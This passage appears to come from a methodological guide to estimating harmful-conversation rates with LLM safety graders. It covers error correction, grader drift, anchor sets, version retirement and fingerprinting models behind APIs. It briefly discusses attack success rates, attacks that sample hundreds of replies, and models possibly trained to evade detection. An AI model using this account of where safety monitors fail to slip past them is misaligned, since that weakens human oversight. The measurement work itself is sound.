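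That is a good record for a search tool, since every real case it finds is useful. But the 78% measures agreement with another model rather than with experts. If both models missed the same kind of harm, neither the 78% nor the 1% would get worse. To use self-assessment to count cases, a team would need experts to label a sample that includes conversations neither model flagged.

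## Turning grader labels into a rate, and correcting for grader error

A grader can label 99.9% of conversations correctly and still overestimate the rate of a harm by almost a factor of two. Suppose the invented chatbot's grader flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a month with one million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, it flags 900 of the harmful ones and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The organisation counts 1,899 flags and reports a rate of 0.19%, although the true rate is 0.1%.

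### The measured rate and the true rate

The same arithmetic works for any recall and false positive rate:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

A grader flags both the harmful conversations it catches and some harmless ones by mistake. When a harm is rare, even a tiny false positive rate can produce more mistaken flags than correct ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the true rate of harm, the share of harmful content the grader catches and its false positive rate to show how sensitive such measurements are, with an example in which the measured rate is 90% too high.

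Missed harm has much less effect on the reported rate. If the grader's recall fell from 90% to 50%, the organisation would report 0.15%, which is closer to the truth even though the grader is worse. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. At a true rate of about 1%, the original grader would miss about as many harmful conversations as the harmless ones it wrongly flagged, so the reported rate would be right by accident. At higher true rates, the reported rate would be too low.

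False positives also make improvement look smaller. If the organisation halved the number of harmful conversations to 500, the grader would flag 450 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones. The reported rate would fall by only 24%.

Grading more conversations reduces sampling error but doesn't correct grader error. With a random sample of 10,000, the reported 0.19% has a margin of error of about ±0.09 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to about ±0.03 points. Grading all one million removes the sampling error, but the reported rate is still 0.19%. A team that publishes only the sampling margin will therefore look more certain of the wrong number as it grades more.

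To recover the true rate, the team can rearrange the formula. The measured rate equals the false positive rate plus the true rate multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by that difference gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the chatbot, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, after *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of people testing positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it.

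The denominator is the grader's informedness. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails if informedness is zero. If it is small, the division magnifies any error in the numerator.

### How much expert labelling the correction takes

The correction needs the grader's two error rates, which only expert labels can supply. Even 100 hours of expert labelling may not measure the false positive rate precisely enough. Suppose experts spend that time confirming that 3,000 randomly chosen conversations are harmless, at two minutes each, and the grader flags none of them. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag none about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the rate could be anything up to about 0.1%. A measured rate of 0.19% would then correspond to a true rate of 0.21% if the false positive rate is zero, or 0.1% if it is 0.1%, and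 the organisation couldn't tell which is right.

Estimating the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points this way would take about 380,000 harmless conversations, or roughly seven years of one expert's time.

Auditing only the flagged conversations takes much less work, because every false positive is among them. The experts read 400 of the 1,899 flagged conversations, chosen at random, and find about 190 harmful. The grader's precision is therefore about 47%, give or take 5 points, which means that between about 810 and 990 of the flagged conversations are harmful. The audit takes 13 hours and also estimates the false positive rate about as precisely as the 380,000 checks would. But precision changes with the share of conversations that are harmful, so the team can't reuse this estimate next month.

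The audit can't show how many harmful conversations the grader missed. The remaining 998,101 conversations contain 100 harmful ones, about one in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 would most likely contain none, and finding none would show only that the grader had missed fewer than about 1,000. The experts would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find ten harmful ones, which is nearly two years' work for one person. Even then, the number missed could be anywhere from about 50 to 180.

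At this scale the experts' mistakes matter too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels carry over into the error rates a team calculates for its grader. An expert who mislabels one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful would wrongly flag about 100 of those 100,000 conversations, alongside the ten that are harmful. A second expert should therefore check every flagged conversation, which adds only about 110 readings.

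A team that can't do this can estimate recall separately by running the grader on conversations that experts already know are harmful. If the grader flags 360 out of 400, its recall is 90%, give or take 3 points. Dividing the 900 harmful flags by 0.9 gives 1,000 harmful conversations, with a margin of about 110. That is a good result for 800 expert labels, but it assumes the 400 known cases are about as hard to catch as those in live traffic. Cases taken from the grader's past flags would inflate the recall estimate, because the grader has already caught all of them. User reports, a different kind of grader, and cases that clinicians write are better sources, though each has its own bias.

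The team can also search where misses are likely. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases are among 10,000 unflagged conversations with severity scores just below the threshold. Reading 1,000 of those conversations would turn up about eight misses. The other 20 would be scattered among nearly a million conversations, so the team should read some of those too and correct for sampling the two groups at different rates.

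### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest samples this way every day, using a system that Dobi and colleagues say has run for more than a year across several policies. The system measures prevalence, the share of all views on a given day that went to content breaking a policy. Each violating image therefore counts in proportion to its views, and an image nobody saw doesn't count.

Pinterest already has models that give content a risk score for enforcement. The measurement system multiplies each item's score by its number of views to set the item's chance of selection. It then weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts one-tenth as much. As long as every item has some chance of selection, the estimate is right on average, even if the risk scores are poor. Items without a score get a typical one so that new content isn't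 left out.

With the same number of labels, sampling by both views and risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Relying on the score much more heavily then made the interval nearly three times as wide, because a few items it had ranked as safe received very large weights when they were sampled. Making the scores worse widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed accurate.

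A language model then labels the sampled items, using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Pinterest optimises the prompt for a low false positive rate while limiting how far recall may fall. Before a measurement can launch, the model and prompt must meet a minimum standard on an expert-labelled gold set, and the resulting rate must be close enough to the rate from the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the grader on fresh gold sets. The checked items come from the same weighted sample because a grader may make more mistakes on widely viewed or risky content, and error rates from a convenient set of examples wouldn't reflect that.

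Pinterest usually publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's and people's labels approaches the smallest change the measurement should detect. The invented chatbot's rate needs correcting by the first test, because the grader's false positive rate is more than half the measured rate.

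Correcting every time isn't always worthwhile, because a team rarely knows a small false positive rate precisely, and subtracting an estimate of it can add more error from noise than it removes in bias. But the first test ignores recall, so only the second could catch an error caused by low recall. With a false positive rate of exactly one-tenth of the measured rate, a grader with 90% recall would give almost the right rate, while one with 50% recall would give a rate 44% too low.

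When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest investigates before trusting the increase. Staff run the grader again on the same items and send experts the flagged items that affect the estimate most. According to Dobi and colleagues, most false positives fall close to the policy line and few are clearly harmless. Pinterest still counts the borderline ones as errors because the rate is supposed to follow the written policy. In many policy areas, ambiguous cases and shifts in the topics people view cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, so labelling more items would not make those rates much steadier.

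Dobi and colleagues report that the system labels content about 15 times faster than human review alone and cuts operating costs by more than a factor of ten. It labels over a million items a day, and a thousand labels cost about 95% less. These savings let Pinterest move from monthly or quarterly studies to daily measurement. But Pinterest keeps its absolute rates for sensitive policies and its graders' absolute error rates confidential, so outsiders can check the statistical method but not what share of a reported rate is false positives.

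### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a rate doesn't require recall or the false positive rate at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average answer on a large dataset. They then measure how far the model is off, on average, on a smaller random sample that people have also labelled, and subtract that error:

corrected rate = grader's rate on everything − (grader's rate on the expert sample − experts' rate on the same sample)

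Suppose the invented chatbot's experts label 10,000 random conversations. They would typically find 10 harmful ones, and the grader would flag 19. The grader's rate on this sample is 0.09 percentage points too high, so the organisation subtracts that amount from the grader's overall rate of 0.19% and gets 0.10%.

The confidence interval is valid however bad the grader is, because the random sample measures the grader's average error whatever its cause. A better grader only makes the interval narrower. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with graders that are biased, graders whose errors are highly correlated, and graders that all fail together on about 8% of items. The intervals remained valid in all three tests. They also remain valid if a team checks the results as expert labels arrive and stops at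 any point, which would invalidate an ordinary interval.

A valid interval doesn't guarantee that the team will need fewer human labels, however. *PPI++* (2023) notes that when predictions are inaccurate, the original method can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. This is likely when the harm is rare. In the sample of 10,000, the grader and the experts disagree on about 11 conversations (ten wrong flags and one miss). The number of disagreements varies from sample to sample about as much as the number of harmful conversations does, so the team would do about as well to ignore the grader and count the conversations the experts labeled harmful.

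*PPI++* solves this by giving the grader less weight when it is less informative. For the chatbot, the best weight is about 0.47, which in effect counts each flag as roughly half a harmful conversation. This makes sense because roughly half the flags are right.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and prove that, for large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random expert sample. Their formulas give these approximate margins for the chatbot, all for 10,000 randomly chosen expert labels and a true rate of 0.1%:

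| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | ±0.062 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.073 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | ±0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±0.047 |

The tuned method narrows the margin of error as much as about 7,000 extra expert labels would, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.15%. The earlier example had a margin of only 0.011 percentage points with 800 labels, because the experts labeled 400 flagged conversations and 400 known harmful ones. For a rare harm, which conversations experts read can matter more than which formula is used. However, the earlier example relied on an assumption about recall that a random sample doesn't need.

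### Reporting the result

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing a rate after the Rogan–Gladen correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for both the limited number of items the grader labelled and the limited number of expert labels used to estimate its error rates. They simulated a model grading 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, with 200 expert-labelled answers for estimating its error rates. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the raw score almost never did.

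They also advise on how to divide expert labels between harmful and harmless items. For the invented chatbot, their rule gives about 50 harmless items for every harmful one, because a small error in the false positive rate changes the corrected rate so much. Pinterest also plans its validation around harmless items.

Sometimes it is better to use expert labels alone than to use them to correct a grader. Lee and colleagues calculated when a fixed number of expert labels gives a more precise estimate on its own. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven models they tested as graders was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The table above also shows expert labels doing better alone for the chatbot with a random expert sample, where the Rogan–Gladen margin is wider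 than the margin from experts alone.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, while Chen and colleagues favour prediction-powered inference, because they make different assumptions about where the expert labels come from. Chen and colleagues assume a random sample of the items being measured. Lee and colleagues want a correction that still works when the expert-labelled set contains a different share of positive items, as gold sets usually do. Suppose half the conversations in the chatbot's gold set are harmful. The grader misses 10% of those and flags almost none of the others, so its rate on the gold set is about 5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the grader's live rate and report 5.1%, about 50 times the true rate of 0.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.1%.

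The correction recovers the true rate only if the grader makes mistakes equally often on the gold set and in live traffic, and gold sets are full of difficult cases. If the false positive rate were 0.15% on the gold set and 0.1% in traffic, the corrected rate would be 0.04%, less than half the true rate. If the gold-set false positive rate were 2%, the corrected rate would be negative, and someone would at least notice the error. The expert labels behind a published rate should therefore come from live traffic, sampled at random or with known weights.

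Readers need further information to judge a corrected rate. The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) includes whether and how the rate was corrected, how many expert labels the correction used, the grader's recall and false positive rate with an interval for each, and which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers. When a grader's informedness is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the formula that gives the most favourable answer.

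### Comparing two systems

Organisations often care less about the exact rate than about which of two systems is safer. The grader's errors cancel in this comparison only if it makes the same errors on both systems, which using the same grader for both does not guarantee.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a grader counts as successful. In its example, half the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates.

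| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Grader's recall | 76% | 90% |
| Grader's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Informedness is also the same, at 60 points for each system, so a team could not tell from either summary that the comparison is unfair. Correcting both results with one set of error rates would widen the false gap between the systems. With System A's rates, the corrected figure for System B is (60% − 16%) ÷ 60%, or 73%, and the gap grows from 14 points to 23.

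Fiedler found this when comparing two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw grades. Correcting the grades with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie. The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with an informedness of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

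Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for Gemma then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, three times the real lead. The data were exam answers, and biology was a particularly bad case. In mathematics, the grader did better and the two models were almost exactly tied, but correcting both models with the same error rates still put Gemma behind with apparent confidence.

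A safety grader's accuracy also varies with the system it grades. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one grader correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests, but 58% of Gemma-27-B's. Human labellers had checked only replies that another grader had flagged, so these figures describe hard cases and don't measure how much harm the graders missed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for every system. They mention an earlier study in which graders often mistook Claude 2.1's way of declining for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

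The systems' success rates must also count the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two attacks on Llama 2. One attack got a single reply to each harmful request, while the other got 392 and effectively succeeded if any of them was harmful. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, the second attack would succeed about 98% of the time. Grader error accumulates in the same way. A grader that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies has about a one-in-three chance of flagging at least one of 392. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many variations of each request looked the most successful, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false positives.

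For a rare harm, a tiny difference in false positive rates can decide a ranking. A rival to the invented chatbot might also have 1,000 harmful conversations in a million, but talk more bluntly about the dangers of self-harm. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the harmful conversations from both chatbots, but wrongly flags 0.2% of the rival's harmless ones instead of 0.1%. It then flags 2,898 of the rival's conversations and 1,899 of the first chatbot's, so the rival looks 53% worse.

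An audit of 400 flagged conversations from each chatbot would expose the mistake. Experts would find about 47% of the first chatbot's flags correct and about 31% of the rival's, or roughly 900 harmful conversations among each chatbot's flags. The organisation would still have to test recall separately for each chatbot, because the numbers of correct flags could also be equal if the grader caught 90% of one chatbot's harmful conversations and 60% of the other's.

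## Telling a changed grader from a changed AI system

Suppose the company that supplies the invented chatbot's grader updates its model, and the grader's false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. The grader still catches 90% of harmful conversations, and the chatbot still produces 1,000 of them in a million. By the measured-rate formula, the grader now flags about 2,400 conversations instead of 1,899, so the reported rate rises by about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.24%. With the old grader, the reported rate would have risen this much only if the number of harmful conversations had grown by over 50%, from 1,000 to about 1,560.

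The monthly figures look the same whether the grader or the chatbot has changed. If the team wrongly blames the chatbot, it may undo a harmless update, and if it wrongly blames the grader, it may ignore a real increase in harm.

Grading last month's conversations again is a cheap way to tell whether the grader has changed, provided the organisation has kept the text and the old labels. If the grader flagged 1,899 of them last month and flags 2,400 of the same ones today, the chatbot can't be the cause, because its replies are identical. A random 100,000 conversations would usually be enough, and this check takes no expert time. Experts only need to decide which labels are better. If they read 100 of the newly flagged conversations and find none harmful, the update has added false positives. If most are harmful, the old grader was missing them and last month's rate was too low.

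### What each re-test can reveal

Re-grading old conversations works because only one thing differs between the two sets of labels. The same approach can isolate other causes.

| Items | New labels from | What the team compares | A change points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | The same grader and prompt | The grader's new labels with its old ones | A fault in the pipeline |
| Old | A new version of the grader | The two versions' labels | Grader drift |
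| New | Experts and the unchanged grader | Their agreement on new items with their agreement on old ones | Content drift |
| Old | Experts, who don't know which items are old | The experts' new labels with their old ones | A shift in the experts |

Grader drift is a change in how the grader labels the same items under the same written definition. Content drift is a change in the items that exposes cases where the grader or the definition works less well. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text, scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its documentation didn't mention. If a chatbot's replies grew longer, more of their harmful passages would come after the cut-off. This content drift could lower measured toxicity even though the chatbot was no safer and the grader hadn't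 changed.

A team that runs only one of these tests can misread the results. If its experts have become stricter, the change in their labels can look like content drift unless the team also has them re-label old items blind. A team that rents its grader may not know whether the model has changed, so in the pipeline test a silent update would look like a fault in the team's own software.

If the grader still gives old items the same labels and agrees with the experts on new items as often as before, a higher rate is probably real. But the chatbot may not have changed, since more users may have started talking about self-harm, giving it more chances to reply badly. The team can check by sending the chatbot the same prompts every month.

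Pinterest runs two of these tests routinely, according to Tian and colleagues. Whenever its specialists add items to the gold set, Pinterest checks the grader against the newest ones. If performance drops significantly, it investigates and may change the prompt. It also periodically reruns the same model and prompt on the version of the gold set used for the original baseline. Since neither the items nor the configuration has changed, a different result suggests a bug, an unintended change in other software the pipeline depends on, or randomness in how the model runs.

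A grader may do worse on new gold-set items even if the content on the platform hasn't changed, because Pinterest deliberately chooses items unlike the ones it already has, to widen coverage. It would be fairer to compare the grader's performance on each new batch with its performance on the previous batch, which Pinterest chose in the same way, than with its performance on the whole gold set. Tian and colleagues describe the design of this monitoring but give no results, such as how often it has caught a problem.

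### Li's anchor-set method

Pinterest's fixed gold set detects a change only when someone runs the test. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) makes the check continuous and adds a rule for deciding whether the product or the grader has changed.

Li's main experiment used replies from AI assistants that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A cheap model scored every reply, and a stronger model, the grader, scored about 30% of them. One monitor tracked these scores and raised an alarm if quality seemed to fall.

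Before monitoring started, Li set aside up to 200 items with human ratings as an anchor set. In the most thorough version, the grader re-scored one randomly chosen anchor after every five new replies. Li recorded the gap between the grader's score and the human rating. The method works even if the grader disagrees with people, because it tests only for a change in the average gap. The anchor set never includes the product's new replies, so the gap can change when the grader changes but not when the product gets worse.

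A team will want to check this evidence continually, but repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run 20 times on independent data, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Li repeated a z-test, a standard test of whether an average has moved, each time the grader re-scored an anchor. The test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. In 16 of the 60 runs where the grader did change, it raised an alarm before the change.

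Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each anchor is re-scored, bets that the grader has become stricter:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (baseline gap − current gap) ÷ 2)

The gambler can set the stake using earlier anchors but not the one about to be scored. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how long the betting lasts or how often anyone checks. If the grader has become stricter, the wealth tends to grow. With a stake of 1 and a grader that scores every anchor 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, each bet adds 5% to the wealth, which passes 100 after 95 anchors. Real scores vary from item to item, which slows the growth.

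Li ran ten of these bets at once, one for stricter and one for more lenient scoring on each of the five ratings, so the chance that any of them would ever raise a false alarm was at most 10%. In practice, the method raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

The final step is to decide what changed. If only the anchors raise an alarm, the method attributes it to a change in the grader. If the quality monitor raises an alarm first, the method waits for a set number of further items and attributes the alarm to the product only if the anchors raise none in that time. If both raise alarms, the method again attributes them to the grader, because the quality monitor was relying on scores from a grader that had changed. A real fall in quality at the same time will therefore go unreported until the team sets a new baseline for the grader.

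Li tested this on a real version change, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The change shifted average scores by at most 0.07, mostly upwards. Li also repeated the experiment on summaries of online posts. The table shows how many of 60 runs detected the change.

| Anchors | Re-scoring | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 new items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
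| 150 | One per 8 new items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | One per 5 new items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring increased together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team needs 200 anchors, or how much adding anchors would help on its own. Each run had 900 items left after the version change, enough for 45 re-scorings in the first row and 180 in the last. The distinction matters for the budget because adding anchors takes expert time, while more frequent re-scoring takes only computation. The 60 out of 60 result also slightly overstates performance. Li reports 97% in a separate comparison that leaves out alarms raised before the change, which suggests that two of the 60 were false alarms that happened to be counted as correct.

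The new version was also easy to attribute correctly because it mostly raised scores, and the quality monitor reacts only when scores fall. For a harder test, Li kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when two seemed to fit. This lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15, which made the product look worse. In 60 runs only the grader changed, and in another 60 the product got worse too. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of the 120 runs. In seven of the other ten, the product had also got worse. With a waiting period of 50 items, the method attributed the change to the grader in 91 runs.

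Too little re-scoring can lead a team to look for faults in a product that hasn't changed, because the quality monitor may raise its alarm long before the anchors do. When Li artificially lowered the grader's scores by 0.25 and re-scored one of 50 anchors for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

These data are all general quality ratings, and a change in the grader affects harm labels differently. Every reply gets a helpfulness score, so a stricter grader affects many anchors. But when the invented chatbot's grader went from a false positive rate of 0.10% to 0.15%, only about one harmless conversation in 2,000 got a different label. Among 200 ordinary harmless anchors, most likely none would change. A harm team should therefore fill its anchor set with borderline replies and compare severity scores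 rather than pass/fail labels. The team can use such a set to detect that the grader has changed, but not to measure how far the reported rate has moved, so it would still need to re-grade last month's conversations.

Because the chatbot has high traffic, its team can re-score fewer anchors per conversation than Li did per item. Li detected the Gemini change after a median of about 500 items, with 100 anchors re-scored. If borderline replies revealed a change equally well, a team with a million conversations a month could re-score one anchor per 1,000 conversations and detect a similar change in about three days.

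Li pools the anchors across topics, so a grader that changed only in how it grades fiction might go undetected. The method also assumes the human labels stay correct. Suppose clinicians come to regard praise for extreme fasting as harmful, and an updated grader agrees with them. It will disagree with the old anchor labels and set off the alarm. The grader has changed, but the new version may be closer to what the experts now believe. Li suggests re-labelling the anchors periodically and setting a new baseline.

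### Perspective API

Perspective API shows what can happen when a widely used grader changes without an anchor set to reveal it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free service in 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't call an earlier version, and Jigsaw told them it could not announce every update.

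Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes to Perspective API affect published results. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 opening phrases from the web that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. The collection's creators had scored the phrases with Perspective API by September 2020, and 21,744 counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same phrases in February 2023, only 11,676 did.

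Many of the new scores look like improvements. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while some phrases containing unusual compound swear words went from low scores to high ones. But even when the grader improves, old and new results can't be compared. Researchers proposing a way to make language models less toxic often copy the scores of earlier techniques from older papers. If they score only their own technique with the updated service, it may look better than it is. One such technique, UDDIA, came from a paper accepted by a conference only a few months earlier. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the same UDDIA outputs, a measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. When they re-scored the older techniques too, UDDIA compared less well with them than it had in the published results.

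The updates also changed the ranking in HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford University. HELM scored each language model's outputs when it added the model and then kept the result. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, re-scoring the outputs of all 37 models changed the measured share of toxic text for 13 of them and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

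Pozzobon and colleagues could attribute the differences to the service because the text was identical each time. They recommended that benchmarks like HELM re-score a control set of texts whenever they add a model, and re-score every earlier model if the control set's scores change. Their control set resembles Li's anchor set but doesn't include human labels, so it can show that a grader has changed but not whether it has improved.

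This remedy will soon stop working for Perspective API. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to re-score old texts or score new ones with it.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new grader on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. The archive contains identifiers and scores only, so researchers have to retrieve the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared. It also preserves only recent scores. A 2020 paper, for example, relied on a model that the public could no longer use even before Jigsaw announced Perspective's shutdown.

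### Pinned versions and their retirement

Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's free moderation service, which flags potentially harmful text and images, could cause the same problem. OpenAI's guide tells developers to use "omni-moderation-latest", a name the company can attach to a different model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a dated name for its moderation model. A team that notes only the "latest" name will have no record of which model produced its labels.

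Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model, a practice called pinning. Pinning protects a measurement from ordinary updates, but only until the provider retires that version. The table combines dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's list of retirements.

| Model | Date in the version name | Retirement announced | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
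| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

These versions last between 14 and 21 months, so a team that wants to measure a three-year trend should expect to change graders at least once. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave GPT-4.1 users three months.

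During the notice period, the team can grade the same month's conversations with both versions and have experts read a sample of the ones where the versions disagree. Suppose the new version flags 500 conversations that the old one passed, and experts read a sample of 100 and find none harmful. At 95% confidence, no more than about 3% of the 500, or 15 conversations, are harmful. The team can then publish both rates for that month and explain that nearly all of the difference comes from false positives. Once the old version is gone, the team can compare the two only on stored conversations that the old one already graded.

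Pinning the model doesn't hold constant everything else that affects the labels. Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so a team that had set temperature to zero for more consistent labels loses that option when it moves to that version. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools, including graders, and a feature for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. An organisation should therefore keep its own copy of the grader's full prompt, together with the model version and settings.

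Hartmann and colleagues recommend models whose weights anyone can download. An organisation that saves a copy can keep using the same grader for years, because no provider can withdraw it. But the grader's errors may increase as conversations change, so the longer a team keeps the same grader, the more the team needs fresh expert labels to check for content drift. Hartmann and colleagues add that people who use such models often fail to record versions of their prompts, so the definition of harm can still change without anyone noticing.

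### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Even a pinned model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because a hosting company may compress the model to save money or change the software that runs it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can detect such a change by sending prompts and examining the answers.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats each answer as a result of the test-taker's ability and two properties of the question, difficulty and discrimination:

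probability of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of passing is 50%. Discrimination is how sharply that probability rises as ability increases. In this study, the test-takers were 192 language models and the questions were about 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks. A model passed an item by giving the answer that earned credit on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request, so "ability" can mean little more than a tendency to refuse. Once researchers know which items best distinguish between models, they can use a much shorter test.

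One of their checks estimates a model's ability from 40 items and compares it with an earlier estimate. Across 8,911 pairs of models, such a test could tell the two apart on at least one benchmark in 99.5% of cases. Most of these pairs were quite different models, so the result is weaker evidence that the test would detect a silent update. Of the 41 pairs that the test could not separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company, and a silent update is likely to produce this kind of pair.

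Comparing individual answers works better for similar models, since those 41 pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers from 16 model listings on 500 selected items and matched them to stored answers. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models and found that two listings apparently offered the same one. Because a model doesn't always repeat its answers, they first measured how often each model's answers to the same item varied. The method shows whether behaviour has stayed the same but can't prove that the weights are identical. They didn't test it on a model trained to evade detection.

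They tested models that answer prompts, not models that grade answers. The monthly check on the invented chatbot could use the same method with fixed prompts. If the chatbot's answers to those prompts change by more than their usual variation, the chatbot has changed, regardless of what its users are talking about.

The same comparison might work for a grader, using its labels on anchor items as the answers. Suppose the old and new versions each wrongly flag 20 of 200 harmless borderline replies, but they flag only five of the same replies. The number of false positives hasn't changed, and the average severity score may not have either, so Li's method could miss the difference. Comparing labels item by item would show that 30 had changed. If the old version's mistakes were mostly about fiction and the new version's mostly about medical advice, the reported rate would rise the next time more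 users asked medical questions.

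## Revising a definition and keeping old and new results comparable

Rewriting a definition can change the reported rate even if the chatbot, the experts and the grader stay the same. Unlike grader drift, a rewrite happens on a date the team chooses, so the team can measure its effect in advance. Measuring it later is much harder, because the experts have got used to the new text and nobody still runs the old prompt.

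### When to revise

A new kind of harm is likely to show up first in experts' objections. If the invented chatbot's clinicians keep using the second field on their labelling form to object to replies that praise users' scars, the definition needs a rule about such replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar revision. The company worked with mental-health experts to update its policies on suicide, self-harm and harm to others, because some dangers become clear only over many messages. A request can look ordinary by itself but alarming after earlier signs of distress, and a definition applied to one message at a time will miss this.

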